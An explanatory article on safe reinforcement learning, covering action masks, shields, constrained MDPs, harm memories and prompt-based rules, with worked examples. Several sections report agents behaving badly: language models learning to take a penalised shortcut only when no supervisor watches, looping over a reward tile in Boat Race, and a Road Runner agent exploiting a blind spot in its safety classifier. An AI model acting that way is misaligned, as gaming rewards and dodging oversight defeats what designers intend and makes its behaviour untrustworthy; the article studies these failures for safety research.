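# Enforcing avoidance in reinforcement learning with explicit rules and memory instead of gradient updates

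## What does it mean to enforce avoidance without changing an agent's parameters?

Engineers can train a reinforcement learning agent to avoid harmful actions, which changes its parameters. Or they can leave the parameters alone and put the prohibition in a list of forbidden actions, a monitor that blocks them, or a record of past harm. Control engineers had the idea of an outside prohibition well before deep learning. The review article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* relates the idea to supervisory control theory, in which a high-level controller disables some of the actions open to a lower-level one, and dates the first use of such blockers in reinforcement learning to 2018.

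### The learning loop

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated warehouse or a physical machine. At each step it observes the current state, picks an action, and receives a new state and a number called the reward. The standard formal model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a table or function giving the probability of each next state after a given action, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

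The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. It is usually written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. In modern systems the policy tends to be a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights and written θ. Training adjusts θ to achieve a high return, which is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted.

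Most training does this by gradient updates, small changes to θ in the direction that raises the expected return. One of the oldest methods is REINFORCE, which Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, writes as

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(G_t - b(s_t))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\big]$$

Here J is the expected return, G_t is the return from step t onward, and b(s_t) is a baseline that estimates the agent's usual return from that state. The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the action taken more probable. The update moves θ in that direction if G_t is higher than the baseline, and in the opposite direction if it is lower.

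An agent that walks into water and receives a penalty becomes slightly less likely to walk into that water again, but nobody can then find the prohibition by inspecting the network. Even Liu's small networks, with two hidden layers of 64 units each, have 4,096 weights between those layers alone, and the agent uses the same weights in every state.

### Where a prohibition can sit

Suppose a robot on an island breaks if it enters the water. Its designers can put "stay out of the water" in at least five places.

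The most familiar way to enforce avoidance is to adjust the agent's weights through training until its policy rarely picks an unsafe move, such as a step into water. *SafeAdapt* (2026) is stricter. It computes a region of parameter space in which, under its assumptions, the policy's top-ranked action is safe in every safety-critical state of the original task, and it projects the parameters back into that region after each gradient step. The guarantee holds only because the method keeps correcting the weights.

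A designer can also write the prohibition into the reward by subtracting points for every step into the water. The common refinement, the constrained MDP, adds a cost function c beside the reward and limits the expected total cost. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe the usual solution, which is to train on the penalised reward r − λc and raise the multiplier λ for as long as costs exceed the limit. But the limit applies to an average, and the penalty has no effect until the agent has been trained on it. *SARC* (2026) uses a counterexample to argue that, in some settings, no finite penalty guarantees that the best-scoring policy obeys a hard rule.

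Between the policy and the environment there is room for separate code. The simplest device of this kind is an action mask, which sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero before the agent chooses. Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth, in *Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications*, give the formula

$$\tilde{\pi}_\theta(a \mid s, G) \;\propto\; \pi_\theta(a \mid s, G)\,\mathbf{1}[a \in A_G(s)]$$

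G is an editable store of rules, and A_G(s) is the set of actions that no hard constraint in G forbids in state s. The indicator **1** equals one for those actions and zero for the rest. Suppose the robot's policy gives "up" a probability of 0.6, "right" 0.2, and "left" and "down" 0.1 each, but "up" leads into the water. The mask removes "up" and rescales the remaining probabilities without changing the parameters θ, so "right" now has 0.5 and the other two 0.25 each.

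A shield does the same job but also accounts for unsafe states that the agent would reach only several moves later. Its designers start from a specification, a precise statement of what must never happen, and use a model of the environment to compute which actions keep the agent clear of unsafe states. The shield may give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from (pre-shielding), or check the policy's chosen action and replace it if necessary (post-shielding). For continuous actions such as motor torques, engineers use a safety filter, which changes the command as little as necessary to bring it within limits. Kushwaha and colleagues note that limits that must hold at every step are hard to learn, and that practitioners often use such external filters to enforce them.

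The prohibition can also be a stored record of harm. *Nociception as a Control Primitive* (2026), which takes its name from the sensing of bodily damage, uses a memory with a very short update rule:

$$P_{t+1}(z) = \max\big(P_t(z),\, i_t(z)\big)$$

For each situation z, the memory stores the worst harm signal i so far, and writing to it requires no gradient. A single bad contact with the water records the harm at full strength, and the entry never fades. A separate trace of uneventful visits is subtracted from this entry, and the result is spread over nearby situations to give the policy an avoidance signal between 0 and 1.

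Finally, the prohibition can be text. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026), a language model with fixed parameters plays short episodes and receives a danger signal, a yes-or-no warning that an action was harmful. The model then rewrites plain-language instructions that go into its prompt for the next round. Each call to the model starts without memory of earlier ones, so everything it has learned about the hazard has to be in that text.

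### Enforced rules and advisory rules

Masks, shields, harm records and prompts are all explicit constraints because they exist outside the policy's parameters and people can inspect or edit them. These constraints can be enforced or advisory. If a rule is enforced, separate code checks the policy's actions and can block them, whatever probability the policy assigned to them. An advisory rule is an input to the policy, which may not follow it.

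An instruction in a prompt is advisory. Gallego's experiments show what that looks like in practice: in a box-pushing grid, the typical run with Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended with no danger warnings, but across three random seeds the final round had anywhere from none to three. (From the totals alone one can't tell whether the text was wrong in the bad run or the model failed to follow good text. An enforced rule can be wrong too, but at least it leaves only one of those explanations open.)

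Whether avoidance is enforced or advisory depends partly on how the system uses a memory or rule store, not only on where the store is located. The harm memory in *Nociception as a Control Primitive* is advisory because the policy reads the avoidance signal and decides how to act. If an engineer added ten lines of code that masked every move into a situation with a high entry, the same memory would become an enforced rule. Khandelwal and colleagues use one rule store in both ways. A network turns the store into a vector that the policy takes as input, which helps the policy behave sensibly under different rules. They state explicitly that this does not guarantee compliance, which comes from the shield downstream. They also explain that ordinary language makes a poor enforcement layer because it is ambiguous and a shield needs criteria that a machine can check. People may write a rule in English,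 but something has to translate it before code can apply it.

Enforcement can fail at grounding, the link between the symbols in a rule and the agent's sensor readings. A mask on "water" protects the robot only if the system recognises water. Khandelwal and colleagues call grounding failure a central risk, since a correct edit to the rules may then change nothing or change the wrong thing. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* similarly acknowledges that a shield can keep an agent out of every state marked as a collision but can't make a vision system classify objects correctly.

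### What counts as "non-gradient"

Enforcement is non-gradient when the step that enforces avoidance changes no policy parameters. The definition needs to be this narrow because almost every system in this area uses gradients somewhere. The agent may still learn the task itself by gradients. A practical test is to freeze the policy, add or delete the rule, and watch the next action. If the behaviour changes at once, the enforcement is non-gradient.

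Action masks enforce avoidance without changing the agent's parameters. So does the safeguard in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which maps each unsafe action to a safe one before execution. The training procedure differentiates through the safeguard so that the policy learns the task with the corrections in place, but the safeguard, not the gradient updates, stops the unsafe actions. *SafeAdapt* has formal guarantees but doesn't qualify, because it enforces avoidance by restricting the weights.

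Some cases are harder to place.

- **The blocker is itself a trained network.** Leike and colleagues mention one such proposal, a learned fail-safe policy that overrides the agent whenever it is about to violate a constraint. The agent's own parameters stay put, so this is non-gradient enforcement, but it isn't an explicit rule, and whatever makes a neural policy hard to inspect applies to the blocker as well. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sits halfway. Its constraints and the preconditions of its actions are explicit logic, while a trained component estimates from raw input which symbols currently hold. One can read the rules but not the grounding.
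- **The rule only alters the reward.** "Subtract ten points for entering water" is perfectly readable, yet with the policy frozen it does nothing, so it falls outside. Khandelwal and colleagues' soft preferences are a mixed case. They can reweight the permitted actions on the spot, or they can enter the reward, and in the latter case a large edit may need some further training before behaviour settles.
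- **The agent updates a table.** Classical Q-learning keeps one number for every pair of state and action, an estimate of future reward, and adjusts it after each experience without any neural network. In a literal sense there is no gradient here. But those numbers *are* the policy's parameters, and they mix harm and benefit in one quantity, so a large enough reward can outweigh a remembered injury. A separate table of forbidden pairs, which the agent's code consults before acting, does count.

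### The usual test bed

Much of this work starts in gridworlds, two-dimensional boards where the agent moves one cell at a time. The best-known set for safety is AI Safety Gridworlds, released by DeepMind in 2017. Its grids are at most 10 by 10. The agent can move left, right, up or down, loses one point per step, typically gains 50 for reaching a goal cell, and has at most 100 steps per episode.

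Each environment in the suite scores the agent with a reward, which it sees, and a performance function, which it never sees. *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017) describes the performance function as measuring "what we actually want the agent to do". In the Absent Supervisor grid, for example, a shortcut crosses a tile where the reward drops by 30 points if a supervisor is present, which happens in half the episodes. The performance function deducts the 30 points every time, so an agent that takes the shortcut only when nobody is watching gets a high reward and a low performance score. Environments like this one are called specification problems, while those in which the two scores are identical are called robustness problems.

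Island Navigation, the source of the robot above, is a robustness problem, so it has no hidden objective. The robot has to reach a goal without touching water, both *during learning* and afterwards. At every step the environment also supplies the number of horizontal and vertical moves to the nearest water cell, and a side constraint requires this number to stay above zero. This constraint is almost an explicit rule, but when the number is one, it doesn't show which side of the robot the water is on. To block only the fatal move, a designer needs a map, a model of where each move leads, or a memory of earlier accidents.

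Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps. Both learned to reach the goal, and both stepped into the water more than 100 times. Leike and colleagues point out that neither algorithm had any mechanism for using the side constraint, so the figure measures how often agents enter the water during ordinary trial and error, not how well constraints work.

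The grid has also become a weak test. It is deterministic and the route is short, so an agent can memorise a sequence of moves, as *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) observes. Language models hardly need to learn it. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four models a text version with no description of the goal or the hazards, and all four scored between 43.7 and 46, where the maximum is about 45. Avoiding a hazard that is drawn on the map therefore seems to be easy for them. The same models did much worse on Absent Supervisor, where GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score.

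Researchers still use small grids. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists both the DeepMind suite and Safety Gym's simulated robots among the field's benchmarks, and *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates its shields on small grids with lava and a pursuing adversary. Gallego's experiments use five of the DeepMind environments, but not Island Navigation.

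### Two claims to test

Advocates of explicit constraints claim that such constraints are easier to audit than trained weights. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that after an edit to the rules, an inspector can check compliance directly, without guessing which of many parameter changes caused which change in behaviour. Gallego makes a similar claim for instructions in plain language. The argument is plausible, but Khandelwal and colleagues offer a position paper with no experiments, and "audit" can mean several things. Liu divides it into six separate properties and finds that a system can have one without another. The properties include whether a log matches what was actually run, how many new situations a set of extracted rules covers, and whether separately trained policies act alike in new states.

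The other claim is that explicit constraints can work beyond toy grids. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that current methods handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. Leike and colleagues were cautious about their own suite, which deliberately excludes the difficulties that come with complexity.

On a 10-by-10 board where only the robot moves, both claims are close to trivially true. There are at most 100 positions and four moves from each, so a complete list of forbidden moves has at most 400 entries, and a person could check it quickly. In a larger environment, nobody can write or read such a list, so designers have to compute the prohibitions from a model, generalise them from experience, or rely on a trained component to recognise the hazard. Each of these is harder to audit than the list.

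## Why not simply train the agent to avoid harm?

A policy trained to avoid harm needs no list of forbidden moves. If a robot loses points for stepping into water, an ordinary learning algorithm will steer it away from the shore. This is useful when the board is too large for a readable list. However, the agent usually has to cause some harm before it can learn from it, and training tends to make the harm rare without ruling it out.

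### Penalties and multipliers

The simplest approach is a fixed penalty p. Whenever the agent does something harmful, it receives r − p instead of its usual reward r. If p is too small, the best-scoring policy can still be harmful. For example, when a dangerous shortcut saves 20 points and the penalty is 10, that policy takes the shortcut. A very large p can also cause trouble, because deep learning algorithms don't always cope with extreme rewards. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained one agent on the game Space Invaders with an algorithm that clipped every reward to +1 or −1, so no penalty could be larger than the points the agent could win.

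The constrained MDP spares the designer from guessing p. With d as the limit on the expected cost, its objective is:

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d$$

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards and costs count for less. The Lagrange multiplier λ then moves the limit into the objective:

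$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

The multiplier λ is the penalty for each unit of cost, and the algorithm adjusts it after each round of training. It measures the cost J_C and updates λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where d is the cost limit and η is a small step size. With a limit of 25, a measured cost of 36 and η = 0.01, λ rises by 0.11 and harm is penalized more heavily. If the cost later drops to 20, λ falls by 0.05 and the policy can take more risk again.

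Because λ responds to harm the agent has already caused, the penalty lags behind the behaviour. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute the oscillations and frequent safety violations of standard Lagrangian methods to this lag and to sensitivity to parameter settings. Their controller cut violations by up to 74%, which leaves about a quarter of them even in the best case.

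Because the limit applies to an average, a policy that causes no cost in 99 episodes and a cost of 100 in the last one satisfies a limit of 1 per episode. Designers can rule this out by setting the limit d to zero. Costs are never negative, so an average of zero means no cost at all. *SB-TRPO* (2025) does this for every method it compares on Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks. But with d at zero, the update raises λ, the penalty weight on harm, after every violation and can never lower it. A policy that keeps a tiny probability of harm in every state also can't meet the limit exactly.

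### One gradient step against one mask

Most neural policies over a handful of actions do keep such a probability, because they end in a softmax. The network gives each action a score z, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With one harmful and one safe action,

$$\pi(\text{harm})=\frac{e^{z_h}}{e^{z_h}+e^{z_s}}$$

Suppose both scores start at zero, so that each action has probability 0.5. The agent takes the harmful action and receives a return of −1. REINFORCE without a baseline changes each score by the product of the learning rate (0.1), the return (−1) and the gradient of log π(harm) with respect to that score, which is 0.5 for the harmful action and −0.5 for the safe one. The harmful score therefore falls to −0.05 and the safe score rises to 0.05, which lowers the probability of harm to 1/(1 + e^0.1), or about 0.475.

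A mask immediately lowers the probability of the harmful action from 0.5 to 0 and raises that of the safe action to 1. It works without the agent first receiving the return of −1, so nobody has to get hurt before the harmful action is blocked.

More gradient steps lower the probability further, but they can't bring it to zero. The exponential of any finite score is positive, so the harmful action would need a score infinitely far below the safe one. Progress also slows down. If the safe action returns 0, the agent learns only when it takes the harmful action, and it takes that action less and less often. Averaging over the agent's choices, the probability of harm after n decisions is roughly 5/n: about 0.005 after a thousand decisions and 0.00005 after a hundred thousand. By then the agent has caused harm some 55 times, and more than half of those came in the first thousand decisions. (A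 computer eventually rounds such a small number to zero, but at this rate no realistic training run would get there.)

A deployed agent can easily get around the softmax by using greedy selection, which means always taking its top-ranked action instead of sampling. In the example, one update is enough, because 0.475 is less than 0.525. But the safety of greedy selection depends on the ranking, which can change if the agent keeps learning.

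### Agents that forget what hurt them

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) gives the classic demonstration, using a toy game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. Each episode starts between 0.25 and 0.75, and each move shifts the player 0.01 left or right, plus random noise of about the same size. The reward at each step equals the position, but a player who goes past either edge falls off and the episode ends. The solution is trivial, since the player only needs to go right below some threshold and left above it.

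Their agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate the future reward of each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It quickly learned to stay on the hill, but with further training it collapsed into always moving right and kept dying periodically. In Cart-Pole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, the same kind of agent settled into a constant failure rate.

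A DQN can forget to avoid falls because its training data changes as it learns. It trains on a buffer of past experience, and once it stops falling, it also stops adding falls to the buffer. After the old falls drop out, nothing in the data contradicts the idea that further right is always better. A large penalty doesn't help, since it leaves the buffer along with the fall. Keeping all past experience only delays the problem, because falls become an ever smaller share of it. Lipton and colleagues point out that an agent that uses a table instead of a network doesn't forget in this way.

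Their remedy was a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. It trains on equal numbers of samples from a buffer of safe states and a buffer of danger states that is never emptied. They then lower the DQN's training target in proportion to the predicted danger. With the fear model, every agent in Adventure Seeker stopped dying within 14 runs.

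A stored record of catastrophic states was not enough by itself, since the agent did no better when Lipton and colleagues simply replayed those states more often. The agent seems to have needed early warning. In Cart-Pole, the bad runs were those in which the fear model predicted danger only five moves ahead, too late to save the pole. The fear model also only changes what the DQN learns, so it can't stop an action. On the Atari game Seaquest, agents with the fear model scored more points but died about as often as agents without it.

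Saunders and colleagues compared a penalty with blocking directly. In their version of Pong, a catastrophe meant moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. One agent received a penalty larger than anything it could win, after an initial period in which a human blocked its mistakes. Its catastrophe rate fell to a low level but did not appear to converge to zero. Another agent had its catastrophic moves blocked throughout, by a human at first and then by a trained classifier, and had no catastrophes at all. By counting how often the blocked agent still *attempted* one, they could separate the effect of random sampling from the effect of continued learning:

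| Attempted catastrophes per episode in Pong | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Samples its actions | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always takes the top-ranked action | 0.079 | 0 |

The softmax accounts for the 0.003, but learning caused most of the trouble. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3.

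Blocking did not prevent every catastrophe either. In the game Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues counted any death on the first level as a catastrophe. The agent found a corner of the screen where an early version of the classifier failed to recognise the danger. After they corrected the training labels, the death rate was 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent without oversight.

Both studies used small networks and algorithms from the 2010s, so their rates are weak evidence about current agents. Forgetting still occurs, however. In 2026, *SafeAdapt* trained a policy to cross a 4-by-4 frozen lake without falling into holes, then trained it further on a lake with the holes in other places. The policy's input included which lake it was on, so it could in principle have learned both. When it returned to the first lake, it fell into a hole in nine runs out of ten. A standard remedy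 for forgetting, penalising changes to weights that mattered for the old task, reduced this to four in ten.

### How often constrained methods still fail

Constrained methods can have high violation rates on current benchmarks. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested PPO-Lagrangian, which combines a widely used policy-gradient algorithm with the multiplier described above, on a simulated car task from Bullet Safety-Gym. Across six training runs with 200 test episodes each, the catastrophe rate was 13.2%, the violation rate 20.8% and the mean cost 36.1. The agents did not sample their actions in these tests, so the softmax tail did not cause these failures. Adding warnings from a vision-language model brought the catastrophe rate to 12.7%, which the paper treats as no detectable improvement.

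These numbers come from one task, with training runs of one or two million steps. Longer training might lower them, and other tasks may be easier. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that safety filters eliminated or sharply reduced violations during training on Safety Gymnasium, and that the filtered agents performed at least as well as agents trained with constrained methods. The comparison somewhat favors filters, because they are built with knowledge of the hazard that a constrained learner has to acquire by running into it.

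### When the reward leaves out the harm

In the cases so far, the agent received a signal when it did something wrong. In June 2026 Çağatan and Zhao studied what happens when the reward is only a proxy for what the designers want. They trained Qwen2.5 language models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on text versions of four DeepMind gridworlds. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model play several episodes from the same start (four here), compares their total rewards, and makes the moves from the better episodes more likely.

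In Absent Supervisor, where the penalty for a shortcut applies only if someone is watching, all the models learned to take the shortcut. At 7 billion parameters, two of three runs ended with a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. The 14-billion model reached about 40 and 25, although the researchers had to stop training before it fully converged. Both gaps are about 15 points, as expected if a model takes the shortcut in every unsupervised episode, because it then escapes a 30-point deduction half the time. In Boat Race, which pays the agent for crossing arrow tiles on a circular track, the 7- and 14-billion models stepped back and forth over one arrow. They earned about 22 visible points and a hidden score near zero, while completing laps would have scored about 50.

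Çağatan and Zhao tried several obvious fixes, and all of them failed. They gave credit for individual steps instead of whole episodes and let the model see ten past moves instead of two. They also told it to explore, which only delayed the shortcut, and rewarded randomness in its output, which changed nothing at a lower setting and made the output incoherent at a higher one. They argue that a language model is competent enough from the start to find the nearest reward, so it never tries the safe route and the algorithm has nothing safe to reinforce.

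Two things limit what follows from this. One is that training did improve the hidden scores. Before training, the models scored between −50 and −62.5 on Absent Supervisor, so even a hidden score near zero, which the smallest models reached, is a large gain. The paper's abstract, which stresses the widening gap, makes the result sound worse than that. The other is that the fault lies in the reward. A designer who knew that the tile was off limits could have masked it, but could equally have charged 30 points for it every time. The experiment shows the danger of leaving a harm out of the reward, and a harm missing from a rule list would go unpunished too. (Gallego's danger signal, which reaches the model separately from the reward, is one response to this problem.)

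The case for an outside rule is stronger in Island Navigation. The models up to 7 billion parameters treated water as the goal, probably because both end the episode. With a penalty of one point per step, an episode that ends in the water after three moves loses about three points, while one that wanders until the 50-step limit loses 50. GRPO therefore reinforced moving into the water. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model avoided this problem and scored close to the maximum, but others did not. A mask on water would have blocked those moves from the start, even if the model still treated water as the goal.

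### What training can do that a list cannot

The best argument for training is that designers can't list every hazard. Saunders and colleagues themselves say that hand-written code for recognising dangerous actions doesn't scale to complex settings with many kinds of accident. Çağatan and Zhao argue that the space of safe behaviour is often too large to spell out.

A trained network can also respond sensibly to a hazard it has not met in that exact form. Çağatan and Zhao's clearest success was on Distributional Shift, a gridworld with lava that tests agents on a layout they did not train on. The untrained models scored around −52 or worse, but after training, validation scores rose and closely tracked training scores at every model size. A list of forbidden cells would have been useless once the lava moved, though a rule against stepping on lava would still have worked if something could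 recognise lava in the new layout.

Training can supply that recognition while the prohibition stays outside the policy. The Pong classifier needed only 120 labelled catastrophes to stop every attempt by agents that were not in its training data, including one trained to seek out the forbidden zone. Road Runner showed the limit of this approach, because the agent's random exploration amounted to a search for cases the classifier missed.

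### Putting bounds on the update

Another reply is to restrict the gradient updates, because ordinary ones can erase safe behaviour. *SafeAdapt*, published in April 2026, does this for an agent that has learned one task safely and now has to learn another.

Its designers begin with a function that labels an action unsafe in a given state if it could lead directly to an unsafe state. They use this function to list every state with at least one unsafe action, along with the safe actions there. The method then searches for the largest box around the current weights (an allowed range for each weight) within which the policy stays safe in all the listed states. It checks a box by passing ranges of numbers through the network instead of single values, which gives worst-case outputs for every weight setting in the box at once. During later training, any weight that leaves its range is moved back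 to the nearest edge of that range.

The test for "safe" is whether a state's m safe actions hold more than m/(m+1) of the total probability. If they do, at least one of them has more than 1/(m+1), while all the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the top-ranked action must be safe. With three safe actions and one unsafe one, the threshold is 0.75.

The resulting guarantee, which covers greedy behaviour on the *original* task throughout the new training, rests on four assumptions:

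- There are finitely many states and actions, so that the list can be complete.
- Every listed state has at least one safe action.
- The starting policy already passes the test.
- The agent acts greedily.

The last assumption matters because an agent that sampled its moves from the same probabilities could pick the unsafe move almost 25% of the time in the example above without violating the certificate. There is no guarantee for the new task.

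Within those limits the method worked. On the frozen lake, all ten runs stayed safe on the first layout and all ten solved the second, though performance on the new task dropped a little on an 8-by-8 board. The method needs the same unsafe-action labels as an action mask, which would also protect an agent that samples its actions. Unlike a mask, *SafeAdapt* produces a policy that is safe without any extra code at run time. The paper argues that a shield can hide the fact that the policy underneath no longer behaves safely.

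Cao and Borrelli (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, need no list of unsafe actions. They start with a simple controller that engineers already trust and add a neural network whose output is zero at first, so that the combination begins exactly as safe as the controller. Safety is a set of scores g(θ), which must stay at or below zero and which the method can measure only by running the policy. It accepts a weight change Δ only if, for every score,

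$$g_i(\theta)+\nabla g_i(\theta)^\top\Delta+\frac{L_i}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\le 0$$

The first term is the current score, the second is the change predicted by the local slope, and the third is an allowance for curvature, where L_i limits how fast the slope can change. The slope cannot be computed directly, so the method uses a cautious estimate from the scores of recent candidate updates. If the ordinary gradient step fails the test, the method takes the closest combination of those candidates that passes. By induction, if the initial policy is safe, every later policy is safe too.

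The proof assumes a safe start and a correct L. Cao and Borrelli estimate L from the steepest change seen so far, which they acknowledge is optimistic, and raise it when a step shows it was too low. They also measure safety on a grid of sample states, so they can miss violations between grid points. In their small control test, a network learned to push an object along a line by imitating a deliberately bad expert, with safety checks at 2,500 combinations of position and speed. The learned policy was stable wherever the trusted controller was, but the expert was not. In a simpler curve-fitting test, the projection kept the network within its limits and a penalty in the loss did not.

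Both methods protect only against harms that somebody has specified, either as labelled actions or as a score to measure. When the agent meets a hazard that nobody anticipated, its behaviour still depends on how well its training generalises.

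## How does a shield work out which actions to block?

A shield has to block every action that could make an accident unavoidable, because blocking only the last step before the accident is often too late. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down well before the edge. A list of immediately fatal actions wouldn't help, because driving on isn't fatal while the brakes could still stop the car. The shield's designers instead find the actions to block by working backwards from the accident.

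### From traffic lights to learning agents

Shields come from hardware design. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, wanted to enforce a few critical rules on circuits that are too complex to verify in full. Their example is a traffic light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller may have car sensors, pedestrian buttons and elaborate timing, but the shield only has to enforce three rules:

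- The two roads never have a green light at the same time.
- Both lights are red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
- Green never passes from one road to the other without a moment of red for both.

A tiny circuit can enforce the first two rules. It allows a green light for the highway unless an emergency vehicle is coming. It allows a green light for the farm road under the same condition, but only if the controller's output doesn't also include green for the highway. The last rule also requires memory, because the shield has to track which road had the green light before.

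Bloem and colleagues required a shield to have correctness and minimum interference, and later work has kept both requirements. Correctness means that the controller and the shield together always obey the rules. Minimum interference means that the shield changes an output only if it has to, and then as little as possible. Without minimum interference, a shield could satisfy all three rules by keeping both roads on red forever. Engineers can build the shield without understanding the inside of the controller, so they can certify the small shield instead of the large controller.

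Harm is visible in a traffic light controller's output, but whether "right" is a harmful action for a robot depends on where the robot is and what happens next. Alshiekh and colleagues, whose paper went online in 2017 and appeared at the AAAI conference in 2018, therefore added a model of the environment. They call it an abstraction because it can leave out anything irrelevant to safety. It must include everything the real environment might do, but it needs no probabilities. It may also include events that never happen in practice, which only make the shield more cautious.

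### Turning a rule into a set of unsafe states

Designers often write the specification in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators about time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". The operator G means "always" and X means "at the next step". In a Pac-Man game, G(¬ghost) means the player never touches a ghost. G(a → X b) means whenever a holds, b holds one step later.

Shields mostly enforce safety properties. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) defines these as properties for which any violation occurs within finitely many steps and cannot be repaired by anything that happens later. "The drone never hits a building" is a safety property, but "the drone eventually arrives" is not, because a drone that has flown for an hour without arriving might still arrive.

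Software can translate any safety formula into an automaton, a machine that reads events one by one and moves between a few states, one of which means "rule broken". For G(a → X b) it needs three states: nothing is due, b is due now, and broken. The designers then pair every state of the environment with every state of the automaton. In an example from Goodall and colleagues, a has just occurred, so b is due. The agent's next action has a 0.7 probability of leading to a state where b holds and a 0.3 probability of leading to one where it doesn't. In the paired model, the first outcome returns the automaton to "nothing is due" and the second moves it to "broken".

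After this step, even a complicated rule has the form "never enter these states". In one of the grids that Alshiekh and colleagues built, for example, the robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. Checking whether the robot is about to break this rule requires both its position and a count of its consecutive steps on the bomb.

### The safety game

The shield's designers then treat the problem as a game for two players. In each turn the agent picks an action, and the environment picks the worst outcome that the model permits. Let U be the set of unsafe states and Post(s, a) the set of states that could follow if the agent takes action a in state s. The algorithm builds up a set D of dangerous states in rounds:

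$$D_0 = U, \qquad D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{\, s : \text{for every action } a,\ \mathrm{Post}(s,a)\cap D_k \neq \emptyset \,\}$$

The computation starts with a list of the unsafe states and adds every state in which each available action could lead to a state already on the list. It repeats this until there is nothing left to add. The states left off the list form the winning region W, from which the agent can always stay safe, whatever the environment does. In each state of W, the shield blocks any action that could lead outside W and permits the rest.

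The shield blocks an action if any of its possible outcomes is a dangerous state. A state counts as dangerous only if all of its actions would be blocked under this rule. So a state in the winning region W may have several blocked actions, but it always has at least one permitted action, since otherwise the algorithm would have added it to D. An agent that starts in W and takes only permitted actions therefore never leaves W, and because W contains no unsafe states, this proves that the shield is correct.

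Alshiekh and colleagues also prove minimum interference. For every action their shield blocks, they construct an environment that fits the model and everything the agent has seen so far. In that environment, the action would bring a real chance of breaking the rule no matter what the agent did afterwards, so a shield that allowed it would fail. Computing the shield takes little time for a model of moderate size, because the time grows in proportion to the number of states and transitions.

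### Five cells in a row

Suppose a robot moves along a row of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, with a wall to the left of cell 0 and a hazard in cell 4. Each turn, it moves one cell left, stays, or moves one cell right. The wind may then push it right, by up to one cell if it began the turn in cell 0, 1 or 2, and by up to two cells if it began in cell 3. The table lists where the robot could end the turn.

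| Cell at the start | Left | Stay | Right | The shield permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 | left, stay, right |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | left, stay |
| 2 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 | left |
| 3 | 2, 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 | 4 | nothing |

At first, only cell 4 is on the list. In the first round, the algorithm adds cell 3, because every action there could end in cell 4. Even "left" could, since it takes the robot to cell 2 and a strong gust can then carry it two cells to the right. Cell 2 stays off the list because "left" leads to cell 1 or 2. In the second round, the algorithm finds that every remaining cell has at least one action that avoids cell 3, so it stops. The winning region is {0, 1, 2}.

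The shield permits only "left" in cell 2. It blocks "right" because that action can lead straight to the hazard, and "stay" because it can lead to cell 3, where every action might be fatal. It blocks "right" in cell 1 because that can also lead to cell 3. A mask that checked only one step ahead would permit "stay" in cell 2, since staying there never leads straight to the hazard.

### When the wind is stronger than the model

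Now suppose the real wind in cell 2 can push the robot two cells, while the model still assumes it can push only one. The robot is in cell 2 and takes the only permitted action, "left". It reaches cell 1, and a gust carries it to cell 3. On the next turn, the wind can blow it into the hazard whatever action it takes. The robot has followed the shield at every step, and the proof contains no mistake, but it doesn't apply to this wind.

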